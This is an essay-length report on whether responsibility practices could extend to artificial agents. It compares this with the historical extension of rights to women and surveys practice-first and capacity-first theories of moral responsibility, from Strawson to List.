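# Can Moral Responsibility Practices Change? The Historical Extension of Rights and the Case of Artificial Agents

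## Rights, responsibility and the argument from history

Moral responsibility is the standing that makes someone open to praise or blame for what they do. People hold one another responsible when they blame, thank, ask for explanations, apologise, forgive and punish, mostly without any theory about it. Together, these shared activities make up a responsibility practice. Ordinary adults take part in it fully. Most people think that very young children and non-human animals do not, and most would say the same of computer programs.

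Who is recognized as having rights and responsibilities has changed over time. For centuries women in many countries could not vote, and under the doctrine of coverture, English common law merged a wife's legal identity into her husband's. In what this report calls the argument from history, some writers infer from the end of such exclusions that our practices could expand again to include animals or artificial agents (software systems and robots that pursue goals and act without step-by-step human direction). The argument takes longer to judge than to state because words like "person", "agent" and "responsible" each have several meanings.

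### Agents, patients and persons

Suppose Ruth goes away for a week and her neighbour Tom promises to feed her cat. On the third day, friends invite Tom to the coast. He decides the cat will manage, and goes. Ruth comes home to a sick animal and a large vet bill.

Tom is a moral agent, a being that can do right or wrong and be answerable for it. The cat is a moral patient, a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Ruth is both. She has a right, a claim on Tom that he keep his word, and Tom has the matching duty. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) links the two pairs of terms in the usual way, with agents having responsibilities and patients having rights.

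A legal person is an entity that the law treats as able to hold rights, duties or both. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise natural persons, who qualify simply by being human, and juridical persons, which are non-human entities with whatever rights and duties the law grants them. Juridical persons include corporations, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. No one thinks the river could do wrong, so legal personhood can exist without moral agency. A statute that made a program a legal person would therefore not by itself make it appropriate to blame the program.

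A person or company can also be liable for a harm, meaning legally required to pay or be punished for it, without being to blame. If Tom had been working for a pet-sitting firm, the firm might well owe Ruth the vet's fee even though its managers had done nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product, such as an automatic cat feeder, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of how people assign responsibility when software advises on bail, cites both doctrines as cases where someone is legally responsible regardless of moral responsibility.

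Something can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it, as when a cat knocks a vase off a shelf.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Ruth probably resents Tom. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the British philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, indignation and other reactions to the good or ill will that people show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* illustrates his point with two equally painful injuries, one accidental and one inflicted out of contempt. The second warrants more resentment because of the contempt.

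So Ruth's resentment should fade if she learns that Tom broke his leg on the first morning and spent the week in hospital. He has an excuse. He is still a responsible person, but he did not show the disregard she thought he had. If she had left the cat with Tom's four-year-old instead, the child would need no excuse, because nobody could reasonably demand better of a four-year-old. Philosophers call this an exemption. People who deny that a program can be responsible usually mean that it is exempt, not that it had a good excuse.

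Philosophers also distinguish *being* responsible, which concerns an agent's relation to an action, from *holding* someone responsible, which concerns how other people respond. One of the main disagreements among the views below is over which of these explains the other.

"Tom is responsible" can mean at least three things, which the American philosopher David Shoemaker calls attributability, answerability and accountability. Tom's neglect of the cat is *attributable* to him if it reflects his character, such as a habit of putting his own fun ahead of his promises. He is *answerable* for it if it reflects a judgment he made, so that Ruth can ask why he thought a trip to the coast mattered more than the cat and can expect reasons. He is *accountable* for it if it shows too little regard for others, in which case Ruth may resent it and seek an apology and perhaps compensation.

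In a healthy adult the three senses usually occur together, which is why people normally use one word for them, but they can separate. Gary Watson, another American philosopher in the Strawsonian tradition, allows that cruel conduct may express a person's real values while a brutal upbringing makes it less fair to hold that person to account. The philosophers whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as "attributionists" reject this split. They think conduct that reflects someone's judgments or moral personality is enough to hold them accountable. The disagreement matters for machines because, if the split is real, a system might be responsible in one sense but not the others, and the question "can it be responsible?" would have no single answer.

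### The argument in steps

The historical half of the argument is widely shared. Slaves, women and indigenous peoples, Chesterman writes, were once property or dependants in the eyes of the law and became rights-bearing subjects through moral and political struggle. The foreword to *The Machine Question*, a collection of symposium papers, describes an ethics that began with "other men", came to include foreigners, women, animals and the environment, and now faces a challenge from intelligent machines. Neither text lays out a formal argument about responsibility. With responsibility as its target, the argument would run roughly like this:

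1. Law and custom once excluded women from full standing.
2. A change in practice ended that exclusion.
3. So the boundary that a practice has at a given time does not prove itself right.
4. Artificial agents now stand outside the boundary of responsibility.
5. So their exclusion might also change.

The step to (3) is good, but it relies on the unstated judgment that excluding women was wrong. The fact that an exclusion ended does not show that it was a mistake, since practices can also change for the worse. Hardly anyone will dispute the judgment, but it appeals to a standard other than the practice of the time, and anyone who thinks that practices settle these matters will have to say where that standard comes from.

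The reactive attitudes themselves provide separate support for (3). *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper on how people assign blame for robots' errors, draws on the philosopher Kate Manne, who holds that these attitudes often follow imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups subordinate. Men who resented a woman for speaking in public really did resent her, but their resentment was not evidence that she had done anything wrong.

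Claim (4) is true as a report of considered opinion. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls it "almost a foregone conclusion" that robots cannot be morally responsible agents, and the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reported that most philosophers agreed about the computers of the day. Ordinary people may draw the line between humans and machines much less sharply than philosophers do. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites an experiment in which participants gave broadly similar blame to a human, a group and an AI-driven robot.

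### Could, will or ought

The word "might" in the conclusion hides three different claims.

One claim is that responsibility *could* extend to artificial agents, meaning that nothing rules it out. This is easy to grant for legal status. Chesterman thinks that most legal systems could give AI systems legal personality now. It is harder to grant for moral responsibility, because a legislature can create a legal person by statute but cannot make resentment fitting that way.

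Another is a forecast that responsibility *will* extend. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines people treating an AI agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, expects the opposite, because he thinks the idea that only real moral agents can bear real responsibility is too old and too deep for human culture to drop. The history of women does little to decide between these forecasts. It shows that one boundary moved under pressure from particular people, many of whom it had excluded, and a forecast about machines would need some account of what would apply the pressure.

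The last claim is that responsibility *ought* to extend to artificial agents. History cannot establish this without a moral premise, and people who agree that responsibility could extend this far can still disagree about whether it should. Chesterman, for example, argues that legal systems need not grant AI legal personality and that, for now, none should. He calls the analogy with emancipation "powerful but perilous", partly because comparing AI with oppressed human beings may trivialise the achievements of the struggle for human rights.

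### From rights to responsibility

Even the modest "could" version of the argument has a gap, because its premises are mostly about rights (the vote, property, recognition as someone whose interests count) but its conclusion is about responsibility. In the terms above, it moves from a history mainly about who counts as a patient to a conclusion about who counts as an agent.

Whether something has rights and whether it can be held responsible are different questions, and the literature often treats them separately. *The Machine Question* opens with who or what deserves ethical consideration, which is a question about moral patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing notes that some authors want to rethink the moral standing of robots, but sets their work aside because it tends not to address responsibility. Gogoshin observes that some theorists admit robots to the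 moral community as patients, although hardly anyone admits them as responsible agents. Infants are an ordinary example of this combination, since they have rights but are not held responsible for anything.

The history of women involves changes in legal liability as well as rights. A wife whose legal identity merged into her husband's lost some of her separate liability, and later reforms restored it. But legal liability is different from moral blame, and a married woman's neighbours in 1800 presumably still thought her capable of doing wrong.

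The two cases also differ in the purpose of inclusion. Chesterman distinguishes an instrumental reason for making something a legal person (it is useful) from an inherent one (the entity deserves it). The inherent reason applied to women, and they were the ones who suffered from exclusion. Some advocates of personhood for AI also appeal to desert. Others want something or someone to be liable when an autonomous system does damage. Their concern is for the victims, and it is hard to see how a program is worse off when nobody blames it.

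A defender of the argument has to add a premise to close the gap. One option is that rights require duties, so anyone who gains rights also takes on duties. Babies are an obvious difficulty for this premise, since they have rights but no duties. A weaker premise is that all these boundaries are human arrangements, and if people have drawn one of them wrongly, they may have drawn others wrongly too. This seems right, but it gives only a reason to re-examine the exclusion of artificial agents, not a reason to expect that the exclusion is a mistake.

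### What can change in a practice

The phrase "practices change" is vague. It can mean a change in who is included, as when women's exclusion ended, or other changes to a practice whose members stay the same.

The conditions for blame can change. The Stanford entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a self-copying piece of code, and lost control of it when it spread far faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, and one could seriously ask whether he had been negligent. Today, people would not accept the excuse that he had not foreseen the spread. Programmers were responsible agents throughout, but others came to expect more foresight of them.

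The *forms of response* can change as well. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that civilised people should stop defending punishment as retaliation for past wrongs and use it only to shape future motives. If everyone had agreed, the same people would still have answered for the same acts, but the consequences would have been different. Chesterman reports that a few writers have proposed criminal trials for robots, with reprogramming or destruction as the punishment.

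Finally, the *concept* of responsibility can change, which makes it difficult to tell whether responsibility has been extended or the subject has changed. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 that artificial agents be accountable without being responsible. They compared them to dogs, which can be the source of a good or bad act and which people correct or punish without thinking them morally responsible. (This sense of "accountable" is much thinner than Shoemaker's, which concerns regard for others.) In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) sketches ways of holding AI systems responsible and concedes that they will depart from the robust responsibility of natural moral agents. Champagne replies that artificial moral responsibility is no more moral responsibility than fool's gold is gold. If he is right, a society could adopt Tigard's proposal in full without extending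 moral responsibility to anything new.

A change in standards of care is easy to confuse with a change in what can be blamed. The worm case shows that standards of care change with experience, which is evidence that responsibility practices are flexible, but it doesn't show whether a worm could ever be to blame.

### Three views of the boundary

How much the argument from history can prove depends on what makes an agent responsible, and there are three main views of this.

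On the practice-first view, being responsible depends on being a fitting participant in a responsibility practice. On the capacity-first view, it depends on the agent's own capacities, regardless of the surrounding practice. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit require that the agent face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options, and control which one is taken. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) applies these conditions to language models. On the choice view, society decides whom to hold responsible and should decide by the effects.

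None of these views implies a fixed answer about machines. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the practice-first view, treating standing as something that human practice confers rather than a capacity that a system has or lacks, yet it concludes that artificial systems cannot bear it. Defenders of the choice view disagree with each other. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends finding ways to hold the AI itself or an associated entity, such as its owner, accountable. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) assumes that accountability exists to maintain or improve society, and infers that only humans should count as moral agents. A capacity-first philosopher who denies that today's systems qualify has to reconsider when the systems change.

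## The view that practices settle who is responsible

On the practice-first view, Tom is responsible because he is the sort of party whom people can fittingly resent, thank and forgive. Nothing deeper has to be true of him first. This reverses the natural explanation, which is that Ruth may resent Tom because he is responsible for what happened to her cat.

The view goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a British Academy lecture on free will. The lecture does not discuss machines, but it bears on them indirectly. If a shared practice makes people responsible, a change in that practice might make new kinds of things responsible too.

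### Strawson's reversal

The lecture joined a debate about determinism, roughly the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Strawson said he did not know what the thesis was. The people he called optimists thought that blame and punishment could be justified even if determinism were true, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. The pessimists replied that a wrongdoer must really deserve blame, and that desert requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out.

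Strawson set punishment aside at first and began with the reactive attitudes. Resentment reflects a demand for some degree of regard. Indignation reflects the same demand made on behalf of others, and guilt reflects the demand people make of themselves. On his account, making the demand is the same as being prone to these reactions, and a morally responsible agent is someone subject to the demand.

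On this view, the optimist is right that blame needs no special metaphysical freedom, and the pessimist is right that "deserved" means more than "useful". The attitudes themselves supply the extra meaning, so they need no further foundation. Shoemaker (2017), in *Response-Dependent Responsibility*, summarizes the resulting thesis as the claim that being responsible is a function of being held responsible. He accepts the thesis but complains that Strawson only states it, and "rather obscurely at that".

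### Excuses and exemptions

The distinction between excuses and exemptions comes from the same lecture, though the two names came later. An excuse leaves the demand for goodwill in place, while an exemption gives people reason to drop it, at least for a time. For Strawson, exemptions covered severe mental disorder as well as childhood. In these cases people can take what he called the objective attitude, and manage, treat or train the person. He wrote of someone seen this way that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

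An agent is exempt from responsibility when people take the objective attitude to it because it is in some way unfit for ordinary relationships between persons. Most people take this attitude to a crashing laptop, which they may swear at but then restart. That alone does not prove that the laptop is exempt, because people can also take the objective attitude to ordinary adults, as a refuge from the strain of a relationship, as an aid to policy or out of curiosity.

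So capacities do matter on the practice-first view. A person with a delusion, for example, may lack a capacity that responsibility requires. The view's distinctive claim is that the needs of human relationships determine which capacities matter and how much, so a theorist could not identify them by studying agents alone.

Children cross the boundary gradually. Strawson observed that parents deal with creatures who are increasingly, but not yet fully, capable of holding and attracting the full range of moral attitudes, so parents treat them in a way that is a compromise and shifts steadily toward how they would treat an adult. He compared the early stages to rehearsals that gradually turn into real performances. A parent who tells a three-year-old that she has hurt her brother's feelings is half training her and half reproaching her. The practice therefore already has a way of admitting new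 members, which works partly by treating children as responsible a little early and depends on their growing up.

### What can change and what cannot

Strawson thought it "practically inconceivable" that human beings as they are would give up the reactive attitudes altogether, even if somebody proved determinism true. In his view, the attitudes come with human society, and as a whole they neither need nor allow a justification from outside. He compared them to the habit of expecting the future to resemble the past, which people did not choose and cannot abandon, although they can refine how they use it. He thought that even if people could choose whether to keep the attitudes, which they cannot, they should decide by weighing the gains and losses to human life, and the truth of determinism would be irrelevant.

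Scholars still disagree about why the framework is supposed to be safe from challenge. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes two common readings. On the psychological reading, people cannot stop having these attitudes, much as they cannot remember everything they hear. On the conceptual reading, nobody can attack or defend a whole practice with notions that the practice itself creates. The book criticizes both readings because neither would lead a reader to expect Strawson to accuse his opponent of a kind of contradiction, as he does twice in the text.

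Strawson allowed "endless room for modification, redirection, criticism, and justification" inside the framework. The attitudes take different forms in different times and cultures, and he admitted that his descriptions of them probably reflected his own time and culture. Psychology has given people good reason to distrust particular cases of blame, which can hide self-deception or sadism. Learning that a practice lacks the good effects people believed it had can also be a reason to drop or change it.

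Strawson did not discuss whether membership belongs to the fixed or the changeable part of the practice. The changeable part seems more likely, since people could go on resenting and forgiving however often the targets of those attitudes changed. He came closest to the subject when he remarked in passing that the demand for goodwill extends, "as we now think, towards all men", which implies that people once thought otherwise. But that sentence is about those on whose behalf one may feel indignation, so it concerns moral patients and leaves open who counts as a moral agent. Throughout the lecture, Strawson also writes of demands that human beings make on one another. Nothing in the lecture rules out extending the practice to machines, but little in it supports doing so.

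### The case for putting responses first

Shoemaker uses comedy to supply the argument he finds missing in Strawson. His examples of things people find funny include Laurel and Hardy failing to move a piano up a long flight of stairs, a ketchup bottle that makes a rude noise, and Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*. One theory of humour is that funny things are incongruous, but a Dalí painting is incongruous and may only baffle people. Another is that funny things break a norm harmlessly, but going to bed without flossing does that too, and it isn't funny. He concludes that the examples have only one thing in common, which is that amusement fits them all. On his view, things are funny because they merit amusement, and there is no separate property of funniness for amusement to detect.

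Shoemaker then makes the same argument about blame, with anger in place of amusement. His examples include a baseball fan who punches a stranger for wearing the wrong cap, a friend who says she visited you in hospital only because it was her Christian duty, and a spouse who forgets the milk. A workman who tosses slate off a roof without checking the ground below is surely blameworthy too, though the danger never crossed his mind. His case counts against defining blameworthy people as those who did something bad voluntarily, under control and knowingly. Defenders of this definition can revise it, for example by tracing his ignorance to some earlier fault, but Shoemaker expects any revision to face counterexamples.

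This is the best positive argument for the view. It shifts the burden of proof but does not settle the matter, since someone may still find a better definition. It is also less useful than it first appears for drawing the boundary between who can be responsible and who cannot, because everyone on the blameworthy list is an adult human. Even if the things people blame adults for have only fitting anger in common, that does not explain why adults, and not infants or dishwashers, are candidates for anger.

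### Vargas and the rebuilt practice

Strawson allowed that responsibility practices could change but offered little guidance on which changes to make. The American philosopher Manuel Vargas offers some in his 2013 book *Building Better Beings*. As a revisionist, he thinks that what people ought to believe about responsibility may differ from what they believe now, so a theory can recommend improvements to the practice as well as describe it.

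Holroyd (2024) explains in *The Distortions of Oppressive Praise* that the theory works on two levels. The first is a rule about desert within the practice, on which people deserve blame if they are responsible agents who did something morally bad in a way that showed ill will. The second is the purpose of the rule. The practice is justified if rules like this one help people become more sensitive to moral considerations. Ruth can follow the rule by looking at what Tom did and why, without thinking about its purpose. Whoever decides whether to keep the rule has to consider whether this kind of blame improves anybody. If it mostly made people defensive and sly, that would be a reason to rebuild the rule.

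Blame can be justified at one level but not the other. Tom might deserve Ruth's blame under the rule, but if blame never improves him, the purpose gives her no reason to blame him in particular. Victoria McGeer, another philosopher in the Strawsonian tradition, has pressed this worry, which Holroyd describes as a possible gap in the justification. Other critics think the whole approach is too timid. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025), the script of a conference talk, quotes Vargas's earlier terms for the changes he had in mind, "conservative" and "modestly revisionary", and objects that small repairs to an unjust system prolong the injustice.

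The purpose Vargas gives for responsibility practices provides a test for artificial agents that Strawson's lecture lacks. Extending blame to a program would make sense if it helped produce agents that are sensitive to moral considerations. Correcting a spam filter changes what it does next time, but hardly anyone would call that moral sensitivity. A more capable system might be a harder case, and the argument would then be about what its sensitivity consists of.

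### Four extensions to artificial agents

In 2009, the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh based an argument about robots on how people ascribe responsibility in practice. As Gogoshin reconstructs it, nobody can look directly into another person's mind, so people ascribe agency and responsibility to one another from how others appear and behave. They do something similar with animals, often crediting them with a will. Responsibility as people actually ascribe it is therefore "virtual", a matter of appearance and performance. Coeckelbergh holds that people already respond to some robots in this way and will continue to, and that they should do so.

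The premise about evidence is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A parent uses a thermometer to tell whether a child has a fever without thinking that a fever is a number on a thermometer. In the same way, Ruth judges Tom by appearances, and if she learns that he spent the week in hospital, she gives up her resentment because the appearances misled her. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe 2020) describes how philosophers have drawn quite different conclusions from the same premise. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose comparison of artificial agents with dogs came up earlier, conclude that the concept of moral agency should not include inner mental states. Johansson keeps them in the concept and proposes only that people treat anything showing the usual signs *as if* it had them. Johansson's version at least allows for the possibility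 that a robot could show those signs convincingly without having mental states.

Gogoshin's own objection to Coeckelbergh is that people's responding to robots in certain ways does not show that robots are fitting targets of the full range of responses, or what competence the practice requires. In her 2021 argument, she tries to identify that competence by looking at what blame and praise do.

Her main example is a man who has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of the match. The friend finds out and resents him. He already knew that he had promised and that, absent some excuse, this was a reason to go, so the resentment doesn't teach him that. The promise would have been just as binding if the friend had never found out. The resentment does give him new things to do, such as apologising, and it stings. According to Gogoshin, the sting is what acts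 on his conduct directly. Next time he may keep his word because he remembers how unpleasant the last occasion was, and nobody watching could tell this from respect for promises.

She also draws support from how people respond to each other's behaviour. People seldom ask why someone behaved well, so a man who carries a neighbour's boxes to impress onlookers gets the same thanks as one who wanted to help. People do ask wrongdoers for their reasons, but the answers are often rationalisations. And by saying nothing when someone merely conforms, people approve of conformity. Gogoshin infers that the practice reflects and trains only the capacity to conform reliably to moral norms. If that capacity is enough for responsibility in humans, a robot that has it is also responsible and belongs to the moral community. She leaves it to engineers to determine whether such a robot can be built, and she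 does not claim that membership would give it the rights that sentient members have.

Gogoshin's account of the sting is persuasive, but her inference from it is weaker. If people cared only about rule-abiding behaviour, excuses would make little sense. A man who misses the move because he was in a car crash has broken the same promise as the man at the bar, but his friend does not resent him once he learns of the crash. Gogoshin anticipates this objection, arguing that inquiries into motives come late, rely on poor testimony and mostly affect punishment. But people can care a great deal about motives even when they have poor information about them.

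The comparison also has a problem. By her own account, the practice works on people through their sensitivity to approval and disapproval. The robot complies without that sensitivity, because its designers build the compliance in. A Strawsonian could therefore reasonably say that the robot behaves as the practice leads people to behave but is not a participant in it.

Gogoshin concedes that a robot cannot feel guilt and that its victims would have nobody to forgive, which could leave a "blame vacuum". She answers that being responsible differs from being someone it makes sense to blame, a distinction she takes from the philosopher Angela Smith. She adds that many human beings, including some who struggle with addiction or mental disorder, also fail to give the people they wrong the response that blame seeks. For robots and such people alike, she suggests "alternative accountability structures",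 institutions that would help the wronged and stand in for the wrongdoer. Her first answer is awkward for a practice-first philosopher, because it separates responsibility from the practice that was supposed to explain it. She also accepts an odd result of her standard, that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity for responsible agency, even though everyone treats them as having it.

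Daniel Tigard's proposal, from the same year, is more piecemeal. He considers Shoemaker's three senses of responsibility separately. Each requires a different feature (character, judgment or regard for others), and on his view a machine that has any one of these features is responsible in the corresponding sense.

A program that decides on loan applications, for example, has no regard for the applicants, so it is not accountable and resenting it would be out of place. It might still be answerable if it can give the reasons that produced a refusal and can change its decision when an applicant shows that one of them is bad. Attributability would need something like a character, and it is unclear whether a stable tendency to be harsh on the self-employed would count. Assessing each kind of responsibility separately leaves open whether a program that is not accountable could be responsible in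 another way. But it is still hard to say whether the program makes judgments or just produces outputs that look like them. Gogoshin notes that, on the account Tigard adopts, an agent with only some of the features would have a restricted place in the moral community, whereas her rule-abiding robots would meet the full threshold for responsible agency.

Behdadi and Munthe think it is no longer useful to ask whether machines can be moral agents. They examine two rival accounts of moral agency. On what they call the standard view, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its actions, and usually consciousness as well. On Floridi and Sanders's functionalist view, an agent needs only to interact with its surroundings, change its own state without immediate outside influence, and adapt how it does so in response to experience. Behdadi and Munthe find the key concepts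 so confused that it is unclear whether the two sides are even answering the same question, yet hospitals, armies and courts still have to decide what to do with the machines.

So they propose asking how, and to what extent, people *should* include artificial entities in practices that normally assume a moral agent. The answer can vary with the practice. A hospital might sensibly require a diagnostic system to explain its recommendations but not let anyone name the system as the party at fault. This question is clearer, but it is different from the question of who is responsible. People could accept the proposal whether they think capacities settle who is responsible or think the boundary is a matter of choice. If people decided to include a machine, it would remain unclear whether they had recognised a responsible agent, created one, or adopted a useful fiction.

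### Was past exclusion a mistake?

A society might never resent women, whatever they do, because nobody there regards women as responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza raised a case of this kind against Strawson in 1993. Shoemaker reports that they also imagined the reverse, a society that resents people with profound intellectual disabilities. Both societies seem to be making a mistake. But if the practice settles who is responsible, the women in the first society are not responsible, and its members are as correct about them as they are about infants.

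Prejudice could produce a milder version of that, though no history of women's legal exclusion is as extreme. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *Online Symposium on An Intersectional Feminist Theory of Moral Responsibility* (2022), Sofia Jeppsson takes up Mich Ciurria's point that people tend to see women as less rational than men. She observes that, on Strawson's picture, seeing someone as largely irrational should modify the reactive attitudes. Strawson's exemptions do depend on how people see an agent, which includes seeing them through a prejudice.

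McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, argues that on what she calls the conventionalist version of the view, being responsible is like being fashionable. A man can be wrong to think that a tucked-in polyester shirt, Bermuda shorts and white knee-socks will impress the neighbours. But if the neighbour edits *Vogue*, and she and her colleagues approve the outfit, it is fashionable, and there is no further fact for them to have missed. Holroyd raises the same problem for praise. The disability activist Stella Young described strangers congratulating her, in effect, for getting up in the morning and remembering her own name. If such praise follows the accepted norms, a conventionalist has to agree that getting up was a moral achievement. Practices can therefore ascribe too much responsibility as well as too little, and a society that admired its chatbots for their courage would raise the same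 doubt.

The objection matters for the argument from history, which uses past exclusions as proof that a practice can draw its boundary in the wrong place. If conventionalism is true, the boundary was never wrong but only changed over time, and there would be no more reason to admit machines than to keep excluding them.

A defender can answer by appealing to the practice's own standards. Suppose people exempt women because they believe that women cannot govern themselves by reason. The practice may well settle that people who cannot do this are exempt, but whether women can do it is a question of fact, and the believers have it wrong. Holroyd doubts that this sort of reply is enough, since the distortions are regular patterns and the fault seems to lie in the norms themselves, not in a few people who misapply them. That objection is fair for the praise Young received. It is less clearly right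 where a whole society shares a false belief, because everyone can be mistaken about who meets a standard without being mistaken about what the standard is. The reply does fail if the norm is just that only men are responsible, because people who exempt women are then applying it correctly.

Shoemaker instead denies that people's actual responses settle who is blameworthy. Many people laugh at the comedian Carrot Top, but one can still insist that he isn't funny. Likewise, someone is blameworthy because anger at them would be *fitting*, whether or not anyone feels it. Women in the imagined society could therefore be fitting targets of anger even if nobody there feels it. This answers Fischer and Ravizza's version of the objection while still explaining blameworthiness ultimately in terms of responses. But Holroyd points out that Shoemaker relies on people with well-honed sensibilities to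 judge what is fitting, and does not explain how to recognise them. In a society that looks down on women, the people known for good moral judgment may look down on them too.

One could give fittingness a firmer basis by treating the practice as evidence of something outside it. McGeer calls this the indicative view and compares responsibility to the colour red. People pick out red things by how they look, and would have no interest in the category if their eyes were different, but the surface property that makes things look red is there regardless. Everyone could be wrong about some red things, for instance in misleading light. This view easily explains the past mistake, because the excluded women had the relevant property all along, most plausibly the capacity to understand and live up to what others demand of them. But the practice then no longer settles who is responsible and only helps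 people find out, so the view has become a capacity-first view with a particular method. Holroyd adds that a badly distorted practice is poor evidence.

We can criticise a practice for failing to serve its purpose without going that far. On McGeer's scaffolding view, blame and praise help to build and maintain the capacities that make people responsible. A society that never asks women to account for themselves withholds that help, so its practice fails to serve its purpose. Vargas could give much the same answer. Even Strawson might have accepted it. McGeer (2014) reads him as partly a consequentialist, and his lecture ends by endorsing the optimist's position, once it is "radically" modified.

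This reply has the uncomfortable implication that, if holding people responsible builds their capacity for responsibility, a long exclusion could have left some of the excluded with less of it. The excluders' low opinion of them would then have been partly true because the excluders acted on it, though the practice would be at fault. Holroyd also observes that praise and blame may train people to fit oppressive norms, and a practice that made wives quick to sense their husbands' displeasure would be building responsiveness of a sort. To rule this out, the purpose of the practices must be defined as building responsiveness to genuine moral reasons, and it is doubtful how well existing practices do that. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility (2023)* recommends accepting a gap between real sensitivity to moral reasons and both the practices and the responsible agency that goes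 with them.

Holroyd concludes that every version of the view needs at least one norm from outside the practice, and proposes that fitting praise should avoid reinforcing oppressive norms and should challenge them where it can. Strawsonians might look for such a norm among dissenters within the society, such as feminists and disability activists, who hold people to account by different rules. They would still have to explain why the feminists improved the practice when some other dissenting group would have made it worse. The practice cannot explain this by itself, because the groups disagree about what the practice should be.

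The remaining option for a committed conventionalist is to accept the conclusion and deny that it is so terrible. In a country where only men may vote, an official who reports that women are not eligible voters makes no mistake. The law is unjust, but its injustice does not depend on anyone getting a fact wrong. Perhaps excluding women from responsibility was also unjust without being an error. Defenders of the practice-first view of responsibility can consistently believe in standards of justice that no practice creates. But the comparison is imperfect. Eligibility to vote plainly comes from the law, whereas a woman who betrayed her friend in the imagined society seems to have earned the friend's resentment whatever the neighbours thought. Anyone who finds that example convincing will soon give up conventionalism.

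The move also does little to support including machines. To call their exclusion unjust, one would have to identify someone it wrongs. Who can be wronged is a question about moral patients, and the practice of blaming agents does not settle it.

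## The view that capacities settle who is responsible

Suppose instead that Ruth made the promise to Tom, and that the year is 1800. She is married, and she agrees to look after Tom's cat while he is away. She understands what a promise is, she knows the cat will go hungry if she leaves, and nothing prevents her from staying at home. If she goes to the coast anyway, she has let Tom down, regardless of what the law at the time says about wives or what the neighbours think women are capable of.

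Anyone who agrees has some sympathy with the capacity-first view. On this view, Ruth is responsible because of what she can understand and control. Her neighbours can be right or wrong about whether she is responsible, but their opinion doesn't determine it.

### Correcting an error about women

The capacity-first view gives a simple account of past exclusion. Women always had the capacities that responsibility requires. People who treated them as less than fully responsible held a false belief about them, and reform corrected that belief, or at least kept it from shaping the law. The conditions for being responsible stayed the same. Similarly, the planet Neptune already existed when astronomers discovered it in 1846.

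The practice-first view had trouble explaining why the feminists who challenged the old practice improved it, when some other group of dissenters might have made it worse. On the capacities view, they improved it because they were right about women. This view also fits how people in such societies probably behaved. A husband who left his wife in charge of the children and the household money, and felt betrayed if she lied to him about either, was already treating her as someone who could answer for her conduct. The way he treated her contradicted his theory of women, and was better evidence of her capacities than the theory was.

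Like the practice-first view, the capacity-first view faces the difficulty that if being held to account helps people develop the capacities for responsibility, exclusion may have damaged those capacities. A capacity-first philosopher can reply that responsibility requires only modest capacities. Poor schooling can make someone look less rational than she is, as Mary Wollstonecraft argued in 1792, but nobody needs schooling to know that a promise binds or that an unfed cat suffers. But if someone were treated so badly that she lacked even these modest capacities, the view would have to count her as exempt and blame whoever treated her that way.

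The error-correction reading greatly weakens the argument from history as applied to artificial agents. If reform recognised capacities that people already had, it sets no precedent for agents without them. The history is still a reason to judge capacities carefully, since people have denied that others could govern themselves by reason despite plentiful evidence that they could, often because the denial suited them.

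Past mistakes about women's ability to reason are a good reason to examine machines carefully, but not much of a reason to expect a particular answer about their capacities. A man who doubted that women could reason could have talked to his sister, and he should have expected her to be much like him because they had the same parents and the same kind of brain. We can't presume that a program is like us in this way. People also make the opposite mistake of crediting things with minds they don't have.

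### List's conditions

List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), adapts the conditions from his work with Pettit into a test of whether an agent is fit to be held responsible:

- Moral agency: the agent can judge its choices right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and can respond appropriately to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to assess its choices in this way, or reasonable access to that information.
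- Control: it has the control required for choosing between its options.

He assumes that these conditions, perhaps with some fine-tuning, are sufficient as well as necessary. A cat pursues goals but can't judge them morally, so it lacks moral agency. Someone trapped where no information reaches them may lack the required knowledge, and outside force or a psychological compulsion can take away a person's control.

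Something that lacks the required capacities doesn't become responsible just because holding it responsible would be useful. List points out that if a hurricane does enormous damage and few humans are to blame, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is responsible, even if people would like to hold someone to account. The same is true of a simple robot.

List thinks a more sophisticated machine could qualify as a moral agent. A moral agent must first be an agent of the ordinary kind, which List defines as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and the ability to act on both. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. The definition does not require an agent to be made of living cells. List even counts some companies as moral agents in their own right, because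 they have procedures for judging what is permissible (ethics committees, for example) and outsiders can challenge their conduct by giving them reasons.

The comparison with companies helps less than it seems to, because a company's ethics committee consists of people, and the company's ability to weigh moral reasons may simply be theirs. List answers that it matters only whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, and that a machine would need a different mechanism to do so. That's fair, but then companies don't show that such a mechanism exists.

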